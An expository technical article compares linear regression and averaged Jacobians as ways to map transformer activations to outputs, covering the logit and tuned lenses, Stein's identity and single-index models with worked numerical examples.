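# Linear regression and Jacobians as ways to find directions in neural network activations

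## Activations, linear maps and the two ways to fit them

A large language model predicts the next word of a text by passing long lists of numbers through dozens of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. To simplify the problem, they often replace all the layers after some chosen point with a single matrix. They can use the matrix to translate the numbers at that point into words, or to find the direction in which to shift the numbers to change what the model writes. They usually get the matrix in one of two ways. Linear regression fits it to recorded inputs and outputs of the later layers. The other method computes the derivatives of those layers, which form a matrix called the Jacobian, and averages the Jacobians over many inputs. The two methods can give different matrices for the same network.

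### The residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps one vector, the residual stream. The vector starts out encoding the token alone, and every layer computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is the layer's update. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, and it is usually several thousand numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back, where it stays unless a later layer removes it.

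Each layer has an MLP, which works on every position separately, and attention, which carries information between positions. Attention gives each pair of positions a weight, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the other positions to the stream at each position. In models that write from left to right, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so an activation can affect the model's output at its own position and at every later one. For example, in the text "the animal that spins webs has", the vector at "has" starts with no information about animals or webs, and attention has to bring it from the earlier positions.

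The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, comes after the last layer. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. A normalisation step rescales the final vector, and the inner product of each row with the rescaled vector is that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

Some recent models, such as the one described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), widen the residual stream into several parallel vectors per position and mix them at each layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such designs.

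### Concepts as directions

Why should a matrix be any use for finding meaning in an activation? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of activations. The classic illustration comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the idea for modern networks. In their definition each concept $i$ has a direction $v_i$, and an activation in which several concepts are present is the sum

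$$h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ says how strongly concept $i$ is present. The concepts themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from concepts to activation has to be linear. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give the example of "Paris", which might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". Researchers generally suppose that a model has far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, and each concept interferes a little with the others.

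The linear representation hypothesis looks false in its strong form. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that all concepts are directions from the weak claim that some are. They list several counterexamples to the strong claim, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept is little evidence about others. Results also depend heavily on how researchers describe the concept. In a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers used "my piece" and "your piece" instead. The main theoretical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, just before the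 unembedding, and the evidence for earlier layers is experimental.

The "direction" of a linear concept can mean two things. A writing direction is the vector by which the activation changes when the network represents the concept. A reading direction is a vector whose inner product with the activation measures how much of the concept is present. Suppose that in two dimensions concept A adds $(1, 0)$ and concept B adds $(1, 1)$. An activation with amount $a$ of A and amount $b$ of B is then $(a+b,\ b)$. Its inner product with A's writing direction is $a+b$, which mixes the two concepts. A's reading direction is $(1, -1)$, whose inner product with the activation is $a$.

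Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the difference between writing and reading directions using a change of coordinates. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, with $A$ an invertible matrix, a writing direction $v$ becomes $Av$, but a reading direction $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. Both are stored as lists of $d$ numbers, so it is easy to use one where the other belongs. Converting between them requires an extra assumption about lengths and angles in the space.

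### The logit lens

A lens is a method that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The simplest one, the logit lens, dates from 2020 and applies the unembedding directly:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus all the later updates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. This replaces the later layers with the identity matrix, which is somewhat reasonable because each layer adds to the stream and leaves the rest unchanged, so a good part of $h_\ell$ may well reach the end intact.

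The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applies the method to a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma, with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Among the layers it shows, the lower ones give "been", "not" and "a", which fit the grammar but have little connection to the subject. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The method often yields nonsense in early layers, partly because the updates from later layers have a nonzero mean. The network may rely on this mean as a constant term, and a lens that omits it gives the unembedding a vector unlike any it normally receives.

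The coordinates also change from layer to layer. A layer can replace the vector that represents a concept with a different one. The activations still contain the information, but the rows of $W_U$ may line up only with the new vector. Belrose and colleagues looked for this drift in the covariance of the activations and found that it changes steadily with depth in Pythia 12B. A few coordinates with very large variance, unevenly spread across layers, add to this mismatch.

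Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's average prediction differed from that of the full GPT-Neo-2.7B model by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of a small Pythia model and one many times its size is 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token at more than half the layers was often the input token.

### One matrix for the later layers

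The natural repair is to replace the identity with a better matrix. The trouble is that the later layers are not linear. Attention weights depend on the activations they are applied to, the MLPs bend their inputs, and normalisation divides a vector by its own size. Write the later layers as

$$y = f(h, c)$$

where $h$ is the activation of interest, $c$ is everything else at that layer, including the activations at other positions, and $y$ is a target such as the final-layer vector. We want one matrix that does the work of $f$ tolerably well for all inputs. No matrix can do it exactly, so the choice depends on which errors matter.

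A regression map takes $n$ recorded pairs $(h_i, y_i)$ and finds the matrix $W$ and constant vector $b$ with the smallest average squared error:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y_i - (W h_i + b) \rVert^2$$

The solution, which Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) set out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, is

$$W = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - W\bar{h}$$

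with bars for averages. The first factor records how target and activation vary together. The second corrects for the fact that the activation's own coordinates vary together. Nothing here requires $f$ to be smooth, or even known. Recorded data is enough, and the target can be anything with a number attached, including a human label such as "this passage is in Spanish". Other losses are possible too: the tuned lens fits its map by matching the model's final probabilities.

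An averaged Jacobian starts from the network itself. The Jacobian $J(h, c)$ is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i / \partial h_j$, the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes as one varies activation coordinate $j$ and holds everything else fixed. For a small change $\delta$,

$$f(h + \delta,\, c) \approx f(h, c) + J(h, c)\,\delta$$

The approximation becomes exact as $\delta$ shrinks to nothing, and it fails sooner where $f$ curves more sharply. A Jacobian belongs to one input. To get a single matrix for all of them, one takes the mean:

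$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(h_i, c_i)$$

Computing an average Jacobian requires access to the network's weights and differentiating through the network, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. It also requires text to run the network on, but no recorded targets or labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) builds its Jacobian lens by averaging Jacobians over prompts and over present and future token positions.

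The curve $y = x^3$, sampled at $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, shows what each method measures. Regression draws the straight line that passes closest to the five points. Because $x$ and $y$ both average zero, the line's slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$, or $34/10 = 3.4$. The Jacobian is the slope of the curve's tangent, $3x^2$. Its values at the five points are 12, 3, 0, 3 and 12, and their mean is 6.

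Both numbers are correct. A line through the origin with slope 6 predicts $y$ much less accurately than the regression line, with squared errors that add up to 82 rather than 14.4. But if all five points move to the right by 0.01, their heights rise by 0.06 on average, which is what the mean tangent predicts, while the regression slope predicts 0.034.

The regression slope can also be larger than the mean slope of the tangents. Suppose a curve is flat at $-1$ on the left, climbs steeply between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and is flat at $1$ on the right. If the recorded points are at $x = -3, -2, 2$ and $3$, every tangent is level and the mean slope is 0. The regression line still rises, with a slope of about 0.38, because the points on the right are higher than those on the left. This difference is real, but small changes to $x$ at the recorded points would not reveal it. For data with a Gaussian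 (bell-curve) distribution, the two slopes are equal under mild conditions, by an identity of the statistician Charles Stein.

The two methods differ in further ways when activations have thousands of dimensions and occur within a surrounding text. The Jacobian holds the context $c$ fixed, but regression does not. If an activation tends to occur in texts that lead to a certain output for other reasons, the fitted matrix includes that association too. Recorded activations fill only part of the space, and Mackey and colleagues show that an averaged Jacobian also depends on how the network behaves just outside that part, where no real text puts an activation. A map fitted to recorded pairs does not depend on that behavior.

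A regression map includes a constant term $b$, but a Jacobian has none because it maps changes in the input to changes in the output. Multiplying a whole activation by $\bar{J}$, as the Jacobian lens does, amounts to treating the activation as a change from zero.

### Predicting, reading and controlling

For any choice of the matrix $M$ used to approximate the later layers, each row of $W_U M$ is a direction in activation space corresponding to one token. The inner product of that row with $h$ is the token's approximate score before normalisation. Whether these directions are good depends on what they are used for.

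One aim is to predict the model's output. Given "The capital of France is", a researcher might stop the model halfway through its layers and try to tell from the activation that it will write "Paris". The guess is correct if it matches the model's final prediction, which is easy to check by running the model to the end.

Another goal is to read intermediate content. Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers "eight". The model may have represented the concept "spider" along the way, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. A lens that maps an early activation directly to "eight" would predict the answer well but would not reveal that concept. Scoring is harder for this goal because the researcher needs independent evidence that the model represented "spider" at all.

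The remaining aim is to control the model's behaviour. Steering changes that behaviour by adding a vector to the activations during a run, and ablation removes the component along a direction to see what depends on it. The best-known example of steering, included in the survey by Lee and colleagues, uses a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing the activation along this direction made the model write about the bridge. Predicting text about the bridge would not have been enough to find this direction, because a regression can give weight to both fog and the bridge if they usually appear together in the recorded texts. It can do so even if pushing the activation towards fog only makes the model write about weather.

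## When an average Jacobian and a regression give the same answer

For the curve $y = x^3$ sampled at five points, the regression line had slope 3.4 and the tangents had a mean slope of 6. Both numbers are averages of the derivative $3x^2$, with different weights. Comparing the weights shows when the two methods agree. Statisticians had worked out most of this comparison before anyone applied either method to a language model.

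### Regression as a weighted average of slopes

Start with an activation that is a single number $h$, with mean $\mu$, and a target $y = f(h)$. The height of $f$ at any point equals its height at some starting point plus all the slope it has passed through since. Writing $f$ this way, taking the covariance with $h$ and dividing by the variance gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = \int f'(t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h-\mu \mid h>t]\;P(h>t)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

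The result comes from Shlomo Yitzhaki (1996), and *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) extends it to several variables. The weights $w(t)$ are never negative and add up to 1. They are largest at the mean of $h$ and fall to zero at the edges of the data.

The mean derivative instead weights the slope at each value of $h$ by how often $h$ takes that value. A slope in a gap between data points therefore affects only the regression. For the five points of the cubic curve, the regression's weight $w$ is 0.3 between $-1$ and $1$, and 0.2 between $-2$ and $-1$ and between $1$ and $2$. The cube's average slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 7 between 1 and 2. The slopes and weights are the same on the negative side, so the weighted total is $2 \times (0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 7) = 3.4$, which is the slope of the regression line.

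Regression can use a function's slopes between neighbouring data points without measuring them, because the function's values at two neighbouring points determine the average slope between them.

### Stein's identity

The mean derivative can also be computed without differentiating $f$. Suppose $h$ has a smooth probability density $p(h)$. The score of the density is the derivative of its logarithm,

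$$s(h) = \frac{d}{dh}\log p(h) = \frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}$$

which is positive where the density is rising and negative where it is falling. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)]$$

The boundary term is missing because it vanishes if $f(h)\,p(h)$ goes to zero far from the centre, which means that $f$ must not grow too fast. For vectors, Yan and colleagues apply the same step to each output coordinate and each input coordinate and collect the results in a matrix:

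$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^\top]$$

Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, proved this identity for use in economics and explained it by imagining that every $h$ increases by a tiny amount. We can find the new average of $f$ by moving each input and seeing how $f$ changes, which involves the derivative of $f$, or by averaging the original $f$ over the shifted density, which involves the derivative of $p$. Both methods calculate the same average, so they must agree.

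If $h$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its log density is quadratic and its score is linear: $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Putting this into the identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1} = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W$$

where $W$ is the least-squares slope. The averaged Jacobian and the regression map are the same matrix. Yan and colleagues credit this Gaussian case to Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*. The proof never uses the assumption that $f$ is close to linear. It can bend as much as it likes, provided it is differentiable and does not grow too fast.

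As an easy check, let $f(h) = h^3$, where $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^3 \cdot h] = \mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3$, and the mean derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$.

Yitzhaki's weight $w(t)$ equals the density $p(t)$ exactly when $p$ is Gaussian. Setting $w = p$ and differentiating both sides gives $p'(t)/p(t) = -(t-\mu)/\mathrm{Var}(h)$, and the Gaussian is the only density that satisfies this equation. For any other density, the two methods disagree on some function.

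### The gap for other inputs

Now let $h$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, but $h^3$ equals $h$ at both points, so the regression slope is 1. The derivative is 3 at both points, so its mean is also 3.

For the cube, the size of the disagreement depends only on how heavy the tails are. When the input has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean derivative is always 3, while the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]$, a standard measure of tail weight. This slope is 1 for the coin flip, 3 for the Gaussian, and 6 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. For Laplace inputs, the regression slope is therefore twice the mean derivative.

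Yan and colleagues derive the gap for any smooth density. They split the score into the part a Gaussian would have and a remainder $r$:

$$s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) + r(h)$$

The remainder is zero everywhere only if $h$ is Gaussian. Substituting into Stein's identity gives

$$W - \mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\;r(h)^\top\big]$$

In the Laplace case, $r(h) = h - \sqrt2\,\operatorname{sign}(h)$, and the right-hand side is $6 - 3 = 3$, as it should be.

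The formula can be taken a little further. Applying Stein's identity to the function $f(h) = h$ shows that $r$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of $h$. We can therefore subtract the best straight-line fit from $f$ without changing the result. If $e(h)$ is what remains of $f$ after that subtraction,

$$W - \mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathbb{E}[e(h)\,r(h)^\top]$$

The average Jacobian and the regression can differ only if the function is nonlinear and the input is non-Gaussian. If the function is nearly linear, the difference is small unless $r$ is large.

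### How much accuracy the gap costs

If someone uses the averaged Jacobian to predict $y$, there are two sources of error. Even the best affine map leaves the error $e$, because no straight line can follow a curve. And the averaged Jacobian is usually not the best map. Yan and colleagues combine the two in an "overall bias":

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 + \lVert W - \mathbb{E}[J]\rVert_F^2$$

where the last term is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix.

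This sum looks wrong because its terms have different units. The first is in units of output squared, and the second is in units of output squared per unit of input squared. Making all activations ten times larger and adjusting the map to match leaves every prediction the same but reduces the second term by a factor of 100.

The correct formula weights the matrix error by the covariance of the activations. For any slope matrix $A$, used with the best constant for that slope,

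$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - \bar y - A(h-\mu)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big((W-A)\,\Sigma\,(W-A)^\top\big)$$

There is no cross term, because the leftover error of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with $h$. For the five points of the cube, the regression line has a mean squared error of $14.4/5 = 2.88$. The tangent slope of 6 differs from the regression slope by 2.6, and the variance of $x$ is 2, so the extra error is $2.6^2 \times 2 = 13.52$. The total is 16.4, which matches the $82/5$ found earlier. Yan and colleagues' formula would give 9.64.

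The two formulas agree when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. For transformer activations, $\Sigma$ is far from the identity because a few coordinates have high variance. A slope error along one of those coordinates makes predictions much worse, while an equally large error along a coordinate that hardly varies barely affects them. That second error could still matter a great deal for steering, which may push activations along such a low-variance direction.

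Using $Ah$ as the prediction with no constant term, as the Jacobian lens does, adds $\lVert \bar y - A\mu\rVert^2$ to the squared error.

Yan and colleagues measured the two biases at each layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They found that both shrink as the starting layer gets closer to the final one, and they report that the measured overall error supports their theory. They conclude that nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations explain why the Jacobian lens fails in early layers. That is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence that the Gaussian approximation is good. The average Jacobian and the regression can differ only if the remaining layers are nonlinear, and fewer layers means less nonlinearity, so both biases would tend to shrink whatever the distribution of activations.

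Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument altogether. They point out that transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and they explain the lens by how small disturbances grow across layers. They are right that the equality does not apply, but how far apart the two matrices are in a real model also depends on how nonlinear the later layers are for the activations that occur. The cube is an extreme case because most of its value comes from the tails, where the distributions differ.

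### Getting the direction right

For some purposes only the direction of a vector matters. A researcher who wants a steering vector can choose its length separately. Suppose the score of some token depends on the activation through a single direction $\beta$:

$$y = g(\beta^\top h) + \text{noise}$$

with $g$ an unknown curve. Statisticians call this a single-index model.

The averaged Jacobian finds the direction of $\beta$ under almost any distribution of activations. The derivative of $y$ at each activation $h$ is $g'(\beta^\top h)\,\beta$, a multiple of $\beta$. Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989) note in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients* that any weighted average of these derivatives is also a multiple of $\beta$, so the method fails only when the average is zero. Härdle and Stoker used this in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*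 to recover the relative influence of different inputs without specifying $g$.

Regression needs more help from the data. David Brillinger showed in 1977 that with Gaussian inputs, the least-squares slope also points along $\beta$, however nonlinear $g$ is. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, give a short proof. Assume that $h$ has mean zero and that its coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, which a change of coordinates can always arrange. Split $h$ into the part along $\beta$ and the part at right angles to it. The two parts are uncorrelated, and for a Gaussian that makes them independent. The part at right angles to $\beta$ is therefore no use for predicting $g(\beta^\top h)$, and regression gives it no weight. In the original coordinates the result is

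$$W^\top = \lambda\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g(\beta^\top h),\,\beta^\top h)}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta^\top h)}$$

The curve $g$ need not even be smooth.

Both methods fail if $g$ is symmetric about the centre of the data, as $g(x) = x^2$ is for Gaussian inputs with mean zero. The inputs and outputs are uncorrelated, so the regression slope is zero, and the average Jacobian is also zero because the negative slopes on the left cancel the positive slopes on the right. Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, warns more generally that an average derivative near zero can hide large effects of opposite sign.

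Brillinger's result also holds under a weaker condition than a Gaussian distribution. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) requires only that the average of $h$ among activations with the same value of $\beta^\top h$ change linearly with that value. Distributions whose contours are ellipses satisfy this, including some with very heavy tails, so heavy tails can change the length of a regression vector without changing its direction. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extends the result from least squares to any loss that is convex in the linear prediction, including the losses of many standard classifiers.

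When the condition fails, Duan and Li bound the angle between the regression vector and $\beta$:

$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{\nu^2}{1-\nu^2}\cdot\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}$$

or 1 if the right-hand side is larger. Here $R^2$ is the share of the variance of $y$ that the regression explains, and $\nu^2$ measures how far the data are from satisfying the condition. They work out the case of two inputs spread evenly over a square, with $\beta = (1, 1/3)$. If the regression explains 90% of the variance, the angle is at most 5.4 degrees. If it explains only 10%, the angle could reach 58 degrees. For a curve $g$ that never decreases, however, it cannot exceed 12.5 degrees at any $R^2$.

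These results are encouraging for regression, though the outlier coordinates in transformers make it doubtful that activations have elliptical contours. A token's score also usually depends on many directions. The averaged Jacobian is then a sum of those directions, each weighted by the mean slope along it, so a method that gets the slopes wrong also gets the resulting direction wrong.

### Rare concepts and saturated functions

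Many concepts are absent from most texts, so a feature $h$ that represents one is usually zero. Suppose $h$ is 0 in 95% of cases and 2 in the other 5%, and a later layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$, which is $h-1$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 when the concept is absent and 1 when it is present. The regression line passes through $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, so its slope is 0.5. The derivative is 0 in 95% of cases and 1 in 5%, so its mean, the average Jacobian, is 0.05.

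If the concept appears, $h$ goes from 0 to 2 and the output rises by 1. Regression predicts this rise exactly, whereas the mean derivative predicts a rise of 0.1. The error matters most when a lens is used to compare concepts. Suppose a second concept is present in every text and raises the same output by 0.2 per unit. The averaged Jacobian gives it four times the weight of the rare concept, even though the rare concept has the larger effect in any text where it appears and the second concept's strength is below 5.

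The slope is 1 at an activation that already contains the concept, so neither number gives the effect of a small push there. Ostrow and colleagues point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. In this example, no activation has a slope of 0.05.

The difference is greater for a saturated function, like the earlier curve with two flat ends. Let $f(h) = \tanh(10h)$, which is almost flat except near zero, and let $h$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The outputs are very close to $+1$ and $-1$, so the regression slope is about 1. The derivative at both points is less than one ten-millionth, so the averaged Jacobian suggests that $h$ has almost no influence on the output. Yet adding 2 to an activation of $-1$ changes the output from about $-1$ to about $+1$, as the regression slope predicts. Adding 0.5 instead barely changes the output, as the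 averaged Jacobian predicts, while the regression slope wrongly predicts a change of about 0.5.

With Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the two methods must also agree on this function, and both give a slope of about 0.79. But roughly three quarters of the mean derivative comes from the 8% of inputs within 0.1 of zero, where the curve is steep. With only a few samples, the estimate of the mean derivative would depend heavily on how many fell in that range.

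### Activations at other positions

In all the calculations so far, $y$ depended on $h$ and nothing else. Suppose instead that

$$y = h + 2c$$

where $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1 everywhere. A regression on $h$ alone gives $\mathrm{Cov}(y,h) = 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$. The function is linear and the inputs are Gaussian, and still the two methods disagree.

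The extra 1 comes from $c$. When $h$ is high, $c$ tends to be high as well, and regression attributes part of the effect of $c$ to $h$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A regression on both variables would give the right coefficients, 1 and 2. For vectors with $y = Ah + Bc$, the regression on $h$ alone gives

$$W = A + B\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Stein's identity still holds here, but for a different function. The average of $y$ among cases with the same $h$ is $2h$, and the slope of that function is 2. To get the average derivative with $c$ held fixed, one has to use the score of $h$ given $c$:

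$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = -\mathbb{E}[y\;s(h \mid c)^\top]$$

Zhang proves this for the effect of a small increase in something like air pollution, where $c$ stands for the other ways people differ. Stoker used the same score and noted that one can ignore $c$ if it is independent of $h$. In the example, $h$ has mean $c/2$ and variance $3/4$ given $c$, so the identity gives $\mathbb{E}[y(h-c/2)]/0.75 = 0.75/0.75 = 1$, the correct derivative.

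In a transformer, $c$ is the set of activations at the other token positions. If a text mentions Paris and then France before describing a river, the model's final vector near the end of the text depends, through attention, on the activations at both names. Because the two names often occur together, a regression on the activation at "Paris" also picks up some of what the activation at "France" contributes, which the Jacobian leaves out.

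Yan and colleagues write the average of the present and future final-layer vectors as a function of one activation $h$ alone, so their theorem does not include $c$. Even if activations were perfectly Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian used by the lens would therefore generally differ from the regression map. The difference is probably largest for targets at future positions, because those positions have their own activations and share a subject with $h$.

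Regression on $h$ alone is right for prediction, because if we observe that $h$ is one unit higher than usual, we should expect $y$ to be two units higher. The Jacobian is right for steering in this example, since adding one unit to $h$ during a run should raise $y$ by one.

In principle, one could include the other positions in the regression. If all the activations are jointly Gaussian, the theorem applies to them together, and the part of the regression map that acts on $h$ equals the averaged Jacobian. But a text of 100 tokens with 4,000 numbers at each position would give the regression 400,000 inputs. Also, because all the activations come from the same text, $h$ may vary very little once the others are known, which would make its part of the map hard to estimate.

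Kunievsky shows that, without the Gaussian assumption, the coefficient on $h$ is still a weighted average of derivatives if the average of $h$ changes linearly with $c$. Contexts in which $h$ varies more get more weight. If the relationship between $h$ and $c$ is curved, the coefficient also contains a bias, which can occur even when $c$ affects the output linearly.

The Jacobian also depends on context. Suppose $y = ch$, where $c$ depends on the text. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $c$, so if $c$ is $+1$ in half of all texts and $-1$ in the other half, the average derivative is zero. Attention weights make this kind of interaction common. Mackey and colleagues also built lenses from the Jacobian at each activation instead of an average, and they think dependence on the specific context probably made those lenses noisier.

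### What each method assumes

The regression map is the best affine predictor for activations drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones, whatever the shape of $f$. Interpreting the map as a description of what the network does with $h$ requires assuming that nothing else affecting $y$ is correlated with $h$, and that $f$ is close to linear over the range of the data.

An averaged Jacobian requires a function with usable derivatives. If $f(h)$ is $+1$ for positive $h$ and $-1$ for negative $h$, the derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the averaged Jacobian is zero, but the regression slope is about 0.80 for Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Some language models have real jumps like this because a router picks a few blocks of weights for each token and skips the rest. Even for a smooth function, the averaged Jacobian reliably predicts only the effects of changes small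 enough that the slopes at the recorded activations still apply.

The two methods also need different amounts of data. For a regression with $p$ input variables and $n$ samples, where the true relationship is linear, Duan and Li approximate the average squared sine of the angle between the fitted and true directions as $(p-1)(1-R^2)/(nR^2)$. They measure the angle after rescaling the space by the covariance of the inputs. With 4,000 input variables and an $R^2$ of 0.5, reducing the average squared sine to 0.1, an angle of about 18 degrees, takes about 40,000 samples. Each example gives a full Jacobian matrix, and averaging these matrices does not involve inverting a covariance matrix. Yan and colleagues built the lenses they compared from 200 examples.

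Both maps depend on the texts as well as the network, but they respond to different changes in the texts. If the rare concept appeared in 50% of texts instead of 5%, the regression slope would stay at 0.5, while the mean derivative would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. If $h$ and $c$ stopped being correlated, the regression slope would fall from 2 to 1, while the mean derivative would stay at 1.

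## Maps learned by regression: the tuned lens and its relatives

In March 2023, two groups separately proposed replacing the logit lens's identity matrix with one learned from the model's activations. Belrose and colleagues trained their map, the tuned lens, to reproduce the model's final probabilities. *Jump to Conclusions*, by Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, used ordinary least squares to reproduce activations at later layers. The tuned lens became the standard baseline, and researchers were still training new tuned lenses in 2026.

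### Training a tuned lens

The tuned lens applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ before the logit lens:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant makes up for the later layers' average update, and the matrix corrects for the change of coordinates between layers. Each layer has its own matrix and constant, and the model is left unchanged. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but training took longer and the predictions were often worse.

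To train the lens, one runs the model on ordinary text and records each activation along with the model's final distribution $p$ over the next token. The lens turns the activation into a distribution $q$. Gradient descent then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero if the distributions match and large if $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ considers likely. The matrix starts as the identity and the constant as zero, so an untrained tuned lens is just the logit lens.

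The lens needs no labeled data, because it is trained to match the model's own predictions. Training on these predictions instead of the real next token also means that the lens cannot reduce its loss by learning facts about the text that the model has not learned.

The original recipe trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens in total. Training the lenses for every layer took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia models, and on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens throughout and was far less biased towards particular tokens. On one passage, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the logit lens gave none.

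The learned maps also transfer fairly well. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Their KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of maps trained on Vicuna itself.

### Matching probabilities instead of activations

Least squares would choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the mapped activation as close as possible to the final-layer vector. To see how the KL loss differs, suppose the lens's score for each token $v$ is off by a small amount $\varepsilon_v$. Expanding the divergence to second order gives

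$$D(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p}(\varepsilon_v)$$

The loss is half the variance of the score errors, with each token weighted by the probability the model gives it. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, because the softmax output stays the same. Errors also increase the loss more when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens, a difference that least squares on the final vectors doesn't take into account. If only two tokens are possible and one score is 0.2 too high, the loss is about 0.005 when the model gives each token 50%, but only about 0.0002 when it gives them 99% and 1%.

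The KL loss is therefore roughly a weighted squared error, with weights that change from one text to the next. If the output weights were the same for every text, ordinary least squares would still give an optimal map, because a full matrix has separate coefficients for each output coordinate, so reducing the error in one coordinate never requires a larger error in another. Such trade-offs arise when the weights differ between texts, or when the matrix is restricted, for example by a limit on its rank.

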